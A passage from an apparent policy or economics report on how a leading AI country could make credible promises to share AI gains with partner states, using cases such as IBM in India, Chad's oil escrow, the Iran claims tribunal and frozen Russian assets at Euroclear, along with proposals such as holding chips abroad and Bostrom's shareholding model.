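The company's position gets worse with every improvement in the host's skills, long before the host can match it. Once the host can earn more than 100 alone, no share is large enough to prevent a seizure, so the company stays away. The host can also lose, because it can no longer credibly promise not to seize the company's investment. If the profit it can earn alone rises from 99 to 101, its income falls from about 109 to 101. Opp reaches the same conclusion in a fuller version, in which the company can also protect itself by investing less.

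An impatient host is harder to restrain. With a discount factor of 0.6, the host in this example would seize the output even if it could earn only 51 a year on its own, less than half of what the company earns. This may help explain why Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips' projects in 2007, although Opp cites a study that found national oil companies up to 50% less productive than private ones, with Venezuela's showing the largest gap.

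According to Opp, Bolivia's new government announced in 2006 that it would expropriate the gas industry, then had to abandon the plan because it lacked the expertise. It still got the gas companies to sign new contracts that gave the state much more of the revenue, so its dependence on the companies kept them in business but did not preserve their original terms.

Opp's model also predicts that governments will seize the simplest businesses first. This fits Kobrin's earlier finding that mines, oil fields and utilities faced a higher risk of seizure than factories. Research spending suggests that their technology is simpler. In 2005, American mining and oil companies spent 1.1% of their revenue on research and utilities spent 0.1%, compared with 3.3% for manufacturers. But mines and utilities also have more sunk investment and matter more to national politics, so these figures cannot show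 how much of the higher risk comes from simple technology.

### IBM in India

IBM seemed indispensable to developing countries. It entered India in 1951 and had a monopoly on the computer market there by 1970, according to Scroll.in. Its most popular machine in India, the 1401, was second-hand. IBM refurbished computers that had become obsolete elsewhere and leased them to Indian customers for 850,000 rupees a year, including maintenance.

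In the 1970s the Indian government told foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian subsidiaries, in most cases to 40%. The British computer company ICL agreed, but IBM did not and left India on 1 June 1978 (Dataquest, *1976-1985*). A state company, CMC, took over maintenance of 800 IBM installations.

In Mohan's *IBM 1401 Series in India*, an Indian engineer recalls that customers continued to use the old 1401 computers extensively and had good support. A state company later rebuilt the processor with newer circuits, expanded the memory and made the machine almost three times as fast.

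India also had other ways to get new computers. *Between dependency and autonomy* (Grieco, 1982) found that changes in computer technology and industry structure had improved India's bargaining position. Small computers built from cheap standard chips were becoming good enough for many customers, and in 1978 the government opened that business to private Indian companies. India had been in a much weaker position two decades earlier. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn’t* reports that the Indian-built computer TIFRAC was obsolete almost as soon as engineers finished it, because India lacked the foreign currency to buy larger memory units.

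India had no domestic equal to IBM. A personal blog, amrithk's *The Country That Exported Code But Imported Computers*, reports that by 1976 ECIL, the state's chosen computer maker, was failing to deliver modern, competitively priced machines. But India could maintain the computers it had and buy or build others that were good enough. Indian companies may have lost a lot by going without IBM's newest machines, though nobody seems to have measured the loss.

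IBM had better technology, but it had been leasing its old technology to India, so when it left, customers lost little that they were used to having. An AI partner that supplies only older chips, which the leader can maintain and replace, would have equally little leverage.

### Contributing in instalments

A partner can make the leader depend on it by contributing in stages. If it hands over chips worth 100 in ten equal batches and waits for payment after each, it never risks more than 10 at a time instead of the whole 100, and the leader usually has another batch to lose by not paying. Opp describes a similar practice among carmakers, which produce outdated models in countries where they fear for their technology. The prospect of newer models then gives the government a reason to leave the factory alone.

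A deal with a fixed number of instalments fails because the leader has nothing to gain from keeping its promise once it has the last one. If there are ten batches, the weaker party expects this and withholds the tenth, which leaves the leader no reason to keep its promise after the ninth, and so on back to the first. The same happens when both sides know the year in which leverage will disappear. Likewise, in Opp's model, the company would never invest if it and the host knew they would deal with each other only a fixed number of times.

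The deal can survive if the leader has even a small reason to make the last payment. Suppose the leader would lose 2 in reputation by breaking its promise, each batch is worth twice its price to the leader, and the batches come close enough together to ignore discounting. The partner can trust the leader to pay up to 2 for the last batch, from which the leader gains 2. If the leader refuses to pay for the batch before, it loses that gain as well as 2 in reputation. The partner can therefore trust it to pay up to 4 for that earlier batch, up to 8 for the one before that, and so on.

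If six batches are priced at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 126, a reputational loss of 2 is enough to protect them all. If the same total were split into six equal payments of 21, the deal would collapse, because the leader would rather lose 2 than pay the last 21.

Payments due after delivery should therefore shrink towards the end. A partner can still save its most valuable contribution for last, as Thomas and Worrall's model suggests, but the leader must pay for most of it beforehand and then trust the partner to deliver.

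### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival close

A state that holds back its own AI programme also contributes in instalments, because it can resume at any time. Its threat to resume weakens each year as the state falls further behind. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a pact in which the leader shares enough knowledge to keep the laggard close enough to resume the race.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of producing a discovery, and it sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A state gets the full benefit of what it alone knows, and the two split the benefit of what they both know. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits the state that makes it first and harms the other from then on.

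Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the new knowledge and shares an equal amount of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and each state goes back to acting for itself.

Both states can gain if the leader does the research and shares the results with the laggard. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

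The pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is small, the laggard has a good chance of winning the race and would rather compete than accept second place. If it is large, the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the laggard refuses the pact if it is one discovery behind and the leader refuses if it is three or more ahead, so the pact works only if the gap is exactly two.

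High stakes can make a pact easier to reach. In that example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1, the laggard becomes willing to accept the pact however large the gap is, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer it.

The gap does not always need to fall in a middle range. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard will drop out even if the leader offers it nothing. If they are worth too much, no gap allows a pact. And if accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting.

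Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing where cash payments would fail. Suppose the laggard would give up any race once it was five discoveries behind. If the leader pays it cash to stop research, the laggard learns nothing while the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows. Once the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. A laggard that is four behind expects its payments to end with the leader's next discovery, so it may do better to resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap does not grow.

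Cash fails in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries come slowly, a laggard that is four behind can still expect many payments, and the deal may hold. Stafford and Trager found cases in which only cash works. They also mention that a leader could give the laggard online access to its technology without explaining how it works. That would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would get no better at building its own AI.

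Stafford and Trager found that the pact can sometimes survive without monitoring. The laggard may forgo secret research even if the leader cannot detect it, because a small chance of winning may not be worth the expense and the risk of accidents. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

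Their real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

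Historians disagree about how much of this was a bargain. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States did not commit to helping the countries that signed, and that it helped some that did not sign. Several studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A leader in AI would similarly worry that its rival could use shared knowledge to overtake it.

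The treaty also differs from the model in how long the weaker party's threat lasts. Other countries could still build a bomb after the nuclear powers had one, so they kept their threat. In the model, neither side can do anything more once transformative AI arrives, and the leader does not share that last discovery. The pact gives the laggard part of the gains on the way to transformative AI, but nothing protects its share afterwards. If a state a few steps behind could still build transformative AI after its rival had done so, its threat to resume would last longer.

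### What AI leaders need from other countries

The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power but depends on other countries for much of what goes into its data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses this to argue for an alliance of democracies that would build AI together. The table combines the paper's account of who supplies what with the likely effects if supplies were cut off.

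| Input | Important foreign suppliers | What would happen first if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Existing chips would keep running, but the leader could not replace or add to them |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | Factories would keep working until they needed parts or newer machines |
| Electricity for data centres abroad | The countries that host them | The data centres would stop |
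| Large transformers | Various, with many critical parts from China | New data centres would open late |
| Capital | Europe, Japan, the Gulf states | Construction would slow down |

A supplier can have much more leverage than its sales suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre drawing 100 megawatts can earn nearly $200 million a month, and that electricity usually costs less than a tenth of revenue. A country selling it less than $20 million of electricity a month could therefore stop nearly $200 million in monthly revenue by cutting the supply.

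Suppliers that can delay a project also have leverage. In the same estimates, opening a year late costs an American data centre of this size about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. But a transformer lasts for decades, so the maker loses most of this leverage after delivering it.

Chipmakers are in a better position because data centres replace chips and servers every three to six years, which makes chip supply close to an endless series of instalments.

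Foreign capital is probably the easiest input to replace. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and the United States has the world's largest stock market. An investor has more leverage over a company that is short of money than over the country as a whole.

The partner also depends on the leader, because AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive. A partner that runs a copy on its own soil falls behind if the leader stops supplying new versions. If it needs those updates badly, it may not dare to withhold its chips.

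### Moving the chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The American government has subsidised chip factories at home to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. By building there, TSMC puts itself in the position of Vernon's mining companies, which lost bargaining power to host governments once they had built their mines.

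The factory is harder to take over than a mine because it needs experienced engineers, pure chemicals, spare parts and constant adjustments to the production process. In Opp's terms, the American government might run the factory so badly at first that seizing it would not be worthwhile. The factory would also need TSMC's next production process within a few years. Taiwan's government has wanted TSMC to keep its newest processes at home, much as the carmakers kept their newest models.

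Moving production still weakens Taiwan's leverage, because the leader would have longer to adjust to a cut-off. Suppose that while the factories are in Taiwan, a cut-off would cost the leader 500 a year from next year on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of this loss protects a sharing promise of up to 450 a year. If the leader has factories at home, the loss might start only after three years and be 300 a year, because those factories would keep making older chips. Taiwan could then protect a promise of at most about 219 a year.

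A partner should therefore treat moving a factory as a contribution in its own right and ask for payment before its leverage falls. Teaching local engineers to run the factory and develop its next process would give up more leverage than moving the factory, so the partner should leave the teaching until last. Taiwan may want more than money, since its importance as a chipmaker gives the United States a reason to defend it.

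The Dutch company ASML has kept its position without building chip factories. It is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. A machine installed in Arizona still needs ASML's engineers and spare parts, and newer chips will eventually need newer machines. But ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources from California, so the United States could retaliate if the Dutch cut off supply.

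### Whether AI will replace these inputs

AI could end this dependence faster than host governments ended theirs. A government that took over a mine had to train engineers, whereas an AI leader might set thousands of AI systems to work on chip design, manufacturing and energy at once. The partner would start losing bargaining power before those systems fully succeeded, just as the company in Opp's example loses income whenever the host improves. Better software could also reduce the number of chips needed for the same results, so the leader would lose less if a supplier withdrew.

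The leader would also have a strong incentive to find a replacement. At a discount factor of 0.9, a leader that owes 3,000 a year forever gains up to 30,000 if a replacement lets it stop paying. It would probably replace knowledge-based inputs first, such as chip designs, because AI can produce those without building anything.

Factories, machines and power equipment take longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer in North America averages more than two years and can reach five, partly because each one is custom-made and skilled workers are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. AI could design a better transformer in a day, but somebody would still have to build the factory, obtain the steel and train workers or make robots.

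China's experience suggests that chipmaking is hard to replace. China has put more than $150 billion into its AI industry since 2014, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and expect 1% to 2% in 2026. However, China has worked under export controls, and for most of that time without very capable AI to help. An American leader would already have some of the best factories and machines on its territory.

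Much of the time it takes to open a data centre goes on permits and grid connections. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power within thirteen months, compared with an American average of about two years. A government determined to end its dependence on foreign data centres could remove some of these obstacles by changing its own rules.

If a physical bottleneck does last, it can become more valuable as AI does, unlike most other sources of leverage. Suppose half of the leader's annual income of 1,000 depends on a partner's machines, which gives the partner leverage of 500. If the leader's income grows to 10,000 and half still depends on the machines, the partner's leverage grows to 5,000. That would protect the 3,000 a year owed under a promise to share 30% of income, without collateral.

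On this evidence, suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines will probably have leverage for several years, but it would be rash to count on twenty. Nobody knows when it will run out, which helps because a promise unravels less easily when its end is uncertain. Suppliers of data and designs may have much less time. A partner that expects to be paid long after the leader stops needing it must use its leverage early to get something it can keep, such as ownership or assets the leader cannot take back.

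## Money and assets held by an outsider

A partner that still has leverage can demand escrow, in which an outsider holds money or assets and releases them on agreed conditions. The leader's later willingness to pay then matters less, because it no longer holds part of the money. The World Bank tried this with Chad, a poor, landlocked country that had found oil. Chad promised to spend most of its oil income on reducing poverty, and the Bank could freeze the income in a London account if Chad broke that promise. Chad kept it for less than three years after the oil began to flow.

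### Chad's promise to its poor

Exploration had confirmed oil in southern Chad by 1975, but coups and civil war delayed production for decades. To sell the oil, Exxon and its partners needed a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres to the coast of Cameroon, and the whole project would cost about $4 billion. They worried that the government would expropriate the project once they had built it, and that campaigners would condemn them for working with a brutal regime. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) reports that the companies asked the World Bank to act as an intermediary and that Exxon refused to go ahead without the Bank.

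The World Bank wanted to show that oil could help the poor even in a badly governed country, so it required a law on how Chad would spend the oil money. Chad's parliament passed the law in January 1999. Under it, Chad's royalties and dividends went into a Citibank account in London, and Citibank released the money when the Bank certified that Chad was following the law. The table shows how the law divided every $100 left after debt payments, and what happened to each share when Chad and the Bank renegotiated in 2006.

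| Recipient | 1999 law | 2006 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Health, education, rural development and other priorities | $72.00 | Chad could also spend the money on justice and governance, including the police and the army |
| Fund for future generations | $10.00 | Abolished |
| Doba, the region with the oil | $4.50 | Abolished |
| Whatever the government chose | $13.50 | Increased |

From the start, the law did not cover taxes on the oil companies, which became a large part of Chad's oil income, or the $25 million bonus the companies paid when they signed. President Idriss Déby spent a fifth of the bonus on weapons while Chad was appealing for food aid.

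An oversight committee of five officials and four civil society members was supposed to check the spending. Before the first oil money arrived, Déby had put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, which had a seat on the committee. His supporters in parliament chose two more members, and in 2004 he replaced the head of the supreme court, which gave him influence over another member. The committee still reported overpricing and contracts awarded without competition, but it had no power to make the government act.

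Oil began to flow in July 2003, a year ahead of schedule and before Chad had the staff and institutions to manage the income. By late 2005, Déby was facing rebels, unpaid soldiers and striking civil servants, and he asked for more of the money. The Bank objected, but parliament changed the law. In January 2006 the Bank froze the London account and suspended its loans to Chad, about $124 million of which had not yet been paid out.

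In April, rebels attacked the capital, and Chadian troops drove them back with French help. Later that month the oil minister threatened to stop the flow of oil within three days unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. The Bank gave in at the end of April, and a memorandum in July set out the new terms.

The oversight committee stopped reporting on the budget in March 2007. In 2008, with Chad still not complying, the Bank withdrew from the project and gave up its control of the account. Chad repaid early the roughly $66 million it still owed the Bank for the pipeline. Its oil income that year was $1.2 billion, so the repayment took less than three weeks' income. Between 2000 and 2009, Chad's annual military spending rose from about $14 million to $315 million.

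### What shifted

Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, explain the Bank's retreat with the help of a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In that model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each rejected offer delays it. If side A makes the first offer, its share is

(1 − δB) / (1 − δAδB)

Here δA and δB are the fractions of the gain's value that A and B each keep after waiting one round. If both keep 90%, A gets 53 out of 100. If A keeps only half while B still keeps 90%, A gets 18. The side that loses less by waiting gets more.

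In the 1990s, Chad needed the deal more than the World Bank did. It had no oil income and no prospect of any while Exxon refused to build without the Bank. The Bank had many other countries to lend to, so it could demand a law that took most of the royalties and dividends out of Déby's control.

By 2006 the companies had built the pipeline, so the Bank could no longer prevent the investment by refusing to take part. The freeze still hurt Chad, because Déby was struggling to pay his soldiers, but it now hurt others too. American companies held 65% of the project, and the United States was trying to buy more African oil. France wanted to keep Déby, its ally, in power. Gould and Winters think the Bank gave in to pressure from these two governments, both major shareholders. Déby's weakness helped him, because his allies feared he would fall if the freeze continued.

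The London account should have been unusually good collateral, because it received more money whenever oil income rose. But Chad's government could threaten to stop the oil that funded it, and could raise money elsewhere by taxing the companies.

Gould and Winters doubt that a better design would have saved the promise. The Bank could have demanded real checks on the president's power, but its charter forbids it to interfere in a country's politics, and they think no African leader would have accepted such terms. A former American ambassador to Chad thought even the milder law infringed on the country's independence. A stronger country would be even less willing to let outsiders control its budget.

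### Why the companies did better than the poor

The oil companies kept their fields, the pipeline and most of their terms. But after his victory over the Bank, Déby made Chevron and the Malaysian company Petronas pay a higher rate of tax, which brought in another $450 million. Both companies knew that Chinese firms were ready to take their place. He took no such action against Exxon, which ran the fields.

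The legal difference between the companies' contracts and the law protecting the poor does not explain the outcome. Déby's supporters could change the law, since they held 113 of the 155 seats in parliament, but Chad had also promised the World Bank that it would keep it. Chevron and Petronas had contracts and still paid more. American protection does not explain the difference either, since Chevron and Exxon are both American.

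Each group's leverage over Déby better explains how he treated it. Exxon kept the oil flowing, while Chevron and Petronas mainly supplied capital that Chinese firms could replace. The 2006 agreement took money from the rural poor and future generations and let the government spend more on soldiers and police, who could overthrow it.

Doba's history also fits this explanation. Rebels in the south had fought in the 1990s over who would get the oil money. Déby made peace with the last large group in 1998 and took its fighters into the army, and the 1999 law gave the region its 5%. By 2006 his most dangerous enemies were in the east, and Doba's share was the first thing he cut. One project cannot prove this explanation, but the order in which he broke his promises is hard to explain by law alone.

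A leader's promise to share with poor countries, or with all of humanity, has the same weakness, because most of the people it would benefit supply nothing the leader needs. As in the earlier example of ten partners, a chipmaker could protect them by threatening to withdraw if the leader cheated them. Chad's oil companies had no such arrangement. They had asked for the Bank's backing to protect their own investment, and they lost nothing directly when the government cheated the poor.

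### Iranian money for American claimants

Escrow has worked better between two states that were close to war. In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. In January 1981, Algeria brokered a deal to exchange the remaining 52 hostages for the release of most of the assets. Neither side trusted the other to follow through, so the United States moved nearly $8 billion to an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money after certifying that the hostages had left Iran.

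That arrangement worked for the exchange of hostages, which took a single day, but American companies also had claims against Iran for expropriated property and broken contracts that would take years to decide. The two governments set up the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague to hear them, and put $1 billion of the Iranian assets into a security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. American claimants who won at the tribunal were paid from this account, and Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

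American claimants collected more than $2 billion in this way, over twice the original deposit. The claimants, unlike Crystallex with Venezuela, did not have to search the world for Iran's property. Iran stopped topping up the account in late 1992. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran still had to do so, but Iran did not pay. By then the tribunal had decided nearly all the private claims, and the account held enough to cover the rest.

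Iran's account succeeded where Chad's failed partly because its holder had so little to decide. The World Bank had to judge, year after year, whether a government was spending its money properly, and its shareholders could pressure it each time. The Dutch bank only had to pay the sums the tribunal had fixed. Iran had also agreed to these payments in advance, so it had no legal claim against the bank for making them.

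It also helped that Iran already had no access to the money. The United States had frozen billions of dollars in Iranian assets, and Iran got billions back by leaving $1 billion in escrow. An AI leader, by contrast, would have to give up money it controls, so a partner should look first at assets the leader already keeps abroad.

The account protected only one side. Iran also had claims against the United States, including one over money it had paid before the revolution for weapons it never received. The American government held that money in an account it ran, and Iran waited 37 years to get it back. The United States settled the claim in 2016 for $1.7 billion, of which $1.3 billion was interest.

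### Russian assets in Brussels

A neutral holder can also be tempted. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly €300 billion of Russian assets. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026) puts the amount there at €204 billion at the end of September.

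Russia's central bank had placed this money at Euroclear as part of its ordinary reserves, not in escrow, and Russia never agreed that it could lose the money by going to war. The European Union added a condition afterwards. According to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*, the EU will keep the assets frozen until Russia pays reparations to Ukraine, which Russia says it will not do.

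The assets did not deter the invasion, though it is hard to know why. Russia may not have expected the freeze, or it may have thought the war was worth the loss. If the conditions for a freeze had been agreed in advance, that would at least have ruled out the first explanation.

Euroclear earns interest on the frozen Russian assets it holds. Interfax (2026) puts this income at €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) adds €3.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to more than €20 billion.

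Most of the recent income has gone to the EU, which uses it to support Ukraine. In the first quarter of 2026 the assets earned €1.13 billion. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* reports that €744 million of this went to the EU and €270 million to Belgium in tax, and that Euroclear set aside €65 million. The EU and Belgium would both lose this income if the money went back to Russia. An escrow agreement should not let the holder or its government profit from delay, and could add the interest to the fund instead.

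The larger temptation is to use the money itself. In December 2025, EU leaders considered financing Ukraine with part of the immobilised Russian assets, then decided to borrow €90 billion instead. The idea returned in the summer of 2026, when Ukraine's government expected a $78 billion shortfall for the next year. *Why the EU should take custody of the immobilised Russian accounts* (Kramp-Karrenbauer, Loiseau and Dixon, 2026) proposed moving the accounts from Euroclear to a new EU body as a first step towards using them. *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether such a body could win over Belgium, which has resisted using the assets.

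Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, attacked the idea in November. She argued that people who talk about transferring the assets forget the liabilities, according to Belkin (2026), *В Euroclear объяснили, чем грозит передача активов РФ новой структуре*. Euroclear owes Russia's central bank the money it holds on that bank's behalf. At the end of June, €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet related to sanctioned Russian assets, and the group had about €9.2 billion of core capital, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). If the assets were transferred but Euroclear still owed the debt, that capital would cover less than 5% of the gap.

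The EU could pass a law that moved the debt along with the assets, but Russian courts would not recognise it. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025 and won 18.2 trillion roubles (more than €200 billion) in May 2026. RAPSI's *Суд отклонил кассационную жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд в пользу ЦБ* (2026) reports that Euroclear lost appeals in July and October.

EU law protects Euroclear from the judgment at home, but Reuters notes that the central bank could try to seize its assets in countries friendlier to Russia, such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim* (Landauro) reports that the central bank had taken no steps to enforce the judgment by the end of June, and that Euroclear had asked a Belgian court to block enforcement.

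The credit-rating agency Fitch thought in July that the assets were unlikely to cause Euroclear serious legal or financial trouble over the next 12 to 18 months, but that was before the campaign to move them revived. Urbain has an interest in sounding alarmed, since her company would lose the accounts, but her point about the debt holds regardless. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) also reports her warning that Belgian taxpayers could end up paying, because the Belgian state is a shareholder, and that foreign investors have begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU.

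A country that agreed to hold an AI leader's assets would face both problems. Its own government might want to use them, and the leader might punish it for withholding them. The agreement could reduce the legal risk by stating that the leader loses its claim to the assets once a tribunal finds a breach. Iran's consent protected the Dutch bank in this way. Such a clause would not stop a powerful leader from retaliating by other means.

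### Escrow for an AI leader

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money, other assets or computing power in escrow with an independent third party, and get them back only if it kept its commitments. Their proposal concerns restraint, but a leader in AI could back a promise to share in the same way. They see escrow as one of the more promising signals, but think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

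The first difficulty with assets held by an outsider is deciding when to return them, since a leader that knows the date can wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest setting the date long after the leader reaches some milestone in AI, so that other countries have time to catch up or negotiate. This suits a promise of restraint better than a promise to share, because a partner that expects a share for thirty years gains little from a guarantee that covers only the first five.

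Sharing has a simpler solution, because the leader owes regular payments. Suppose it owes 300 a year and keeps 1,200 in an account that pays the partner, topping it up each year as Iran promised to do. If the leader stops making deposits, the partner still receives its share for four years. The partner also learns of the breach at the first missed deposit, while it may still have chips or electricity to withhold. If it has no leverage left by then, the account only postpones the loss.

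A missed deposit is also much easier to detect than a plan to dominate other countries. A deposit that is too small is harder to detect when the leader owes a percentage of its profits, because the holder would have to see the leader's accounts.

The second difficulty is deciding how much the outsider should hold. As in the worked model, an amount that the leader can afford today may be far too small once AI has made it rich. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount could rise as the leader's economy grows. They also mention assets that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country might well care about losing its founding documents, but a partner would struggle to judge how much, and receiving them would do little to support the partner's people.

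Another approach, used in Chad's account, is for the holder to receive the income before the promise-maker does. Foreign customers of the leader's AI company could pay into an account abroad, and the holder would send 30% to the partners and the rest to the company. The amount passing through the account would grow with sales. To break the promise, the leader would have to persuade the customers to pay the company directly, as Chad's oil minister demanded of the oil companies. Customers who could not do without the AI would probably agree, unless their own governments forbade it.

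### Chips abroad, used from home

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to hold computing power in escrow. The leader would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run its models. The escrow would not need a release date, because the leader could use the chips throughout. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

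Holding chips abroad as collateral is better than locking money away. The leader gives up control of the chips but can still use them, so it can put up much more. If it kept a fixed fraction of its chips abroad, the collateral would grow with its AI industry.

The strength of the threat depends on how quickly the leader could replace the chips. Suppose it earns 10,000 a year in proportion to its computing power, owes 3,000 of that to partners, and keeps half its chips abroad. If it broke its promise and could never replace those chips, it would lose 5,000 a year from the next year on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is equivalent to losing 4,500 a year from the start, which is more than the 3,000 it owes, so it would keep paying. If it could replace the chips in two years, it would lose only 8,550 in today's terms, plus the cost of the new chips, while saving payments worth 30,000. The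 new chips would have to cost more than 21,450, which is over two years of its entire income, to deter it.

The arrangement therefore works best while chips are scarce. A chipmaking partner could strengthen it by refusing to replace any chips the leader forfeits. If the leader makes its own chips, the partner loses this protection along with the rest of its leverage.

The leader could also let the collateral run down. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a stock worth 1,200 is worth about 500 after three years. A leader planning to stop paying would send its new chips elsewhere and wait. The agreement would have to set a minimum amount of computing power abroad and treat a shortfall as a breach. The nearest precedent is Iran's duty to top up its account, which Iran stopped meeting.

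Leaders would also object that the host could interrupt their work over an unrelated dispute. If they kept their best models at home for fear of theft, they would lose less when the host cut them off.

### Whether the leader could take it back

The third difficulty Patell and Guest raise is that a leader strong enough to dominate other countries might also be able to take its assets back by force. They suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach. An aggressive leader would then have to attack its victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder than attacking only one of them.

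Destroying the chips is a less suitable penalty for a failure to share, because it would punish the leader without paying the partner anything. The holder might also hesitate to destroy a superpower's property over a missed payment, since the leader could treat this as an attack. The World Bank gave way to Chad within four months, though it had much less to fear. A milder penalty would be easier to carry out. The holder could disconnect a tenth of the chips for each month that a payment was late and reconnect them when the money arrived. Alternatively, it could rent the chips out and pay the partner from the proceeds.

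Patell and Guest also consider mechanisms that would lock or destroy a leader's assets automatically, so that a nervous holder wouldn't have to decide. They propose these for detecting a first strike. If the mechanisms were used for late payments, a false alarm would be expensive, and a leader with very capable AI might disable them before breaking its promise.

Spreading the chips among several countries would make them harder to recover, but each host might wait for another to act first. A leader would be most reluctant to seize chips in a country with nuclear weapons. However, such a country would probably have its own AI programme and a strong reason to keep the chips for itself.

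## Shares in AI companies as a promise to share

A partner that expects to lose its leverage can ask for shares in an AI company instead of later payments. The shares gain value as the company's profits grow, so the partner doesn't have to negotiate a new amount each time. A leader that owes 300 a year can break its promise by not paying, but the partner owns its shares from the start, so the leader would have to seize, tax or dilute them, which courts and other owners would notice.

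### Bostrom's proposal

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) applies this idea to AGI. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to anyone in the world, including the governments of rival states. A single country might own up to 20%. The companies' home government, which Bostrom mostly assumes is American, would still regulate them and could stop them from releasing dangerous products. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes on them, or force foreigners to sell.

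Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Bostrom prefers share ownership in AI companies to a new international organisation mainly because property law already exists and people trust it, whereas a treaty body could take years to set up. A rival state that owned part of the leading company would also have somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it. The present system already allows some of this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and expects governance to need rethinking after that.

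Two promises protect the foreign shareholder. The company promises a part of its profits, and the company's home government promises not to interfere with the company or its owners. Most of Bostrom's safeguards concern the government's promise.

| Safeguard | Kind of device | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges by officials | None by itself, since a broken pledge costs only reputation | The next government can ignore them |
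| Treaties and laws | Enforced by a third party | The leader can invoke exceptions or change the law |
| Overseas holding companies for patents and model weights | Partly removes the option to breach | The people who can copy the weights live in the home country |
| Data centres in several countries | Collateral | The leader may be able to replace them |
| Remote off-switches held by foreign governments | Enforced by the partner | The leader can disable switches on its own soil |
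| Powerful shareholders at home | Enforced by the leader's own citizens | They may gain if only foreigners lose |

The off-switch would shut down the data centres unless they received regular signed messages from a group of countries. Suppose nine countries each hold a key, and the data centres need messages from at least four of them to keep running. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not. This gives foreign owners a veto that no single country can abuse. The veto depends on the switch working, though, and a government planning to seize the company would first have its engineers try to disable the switch.

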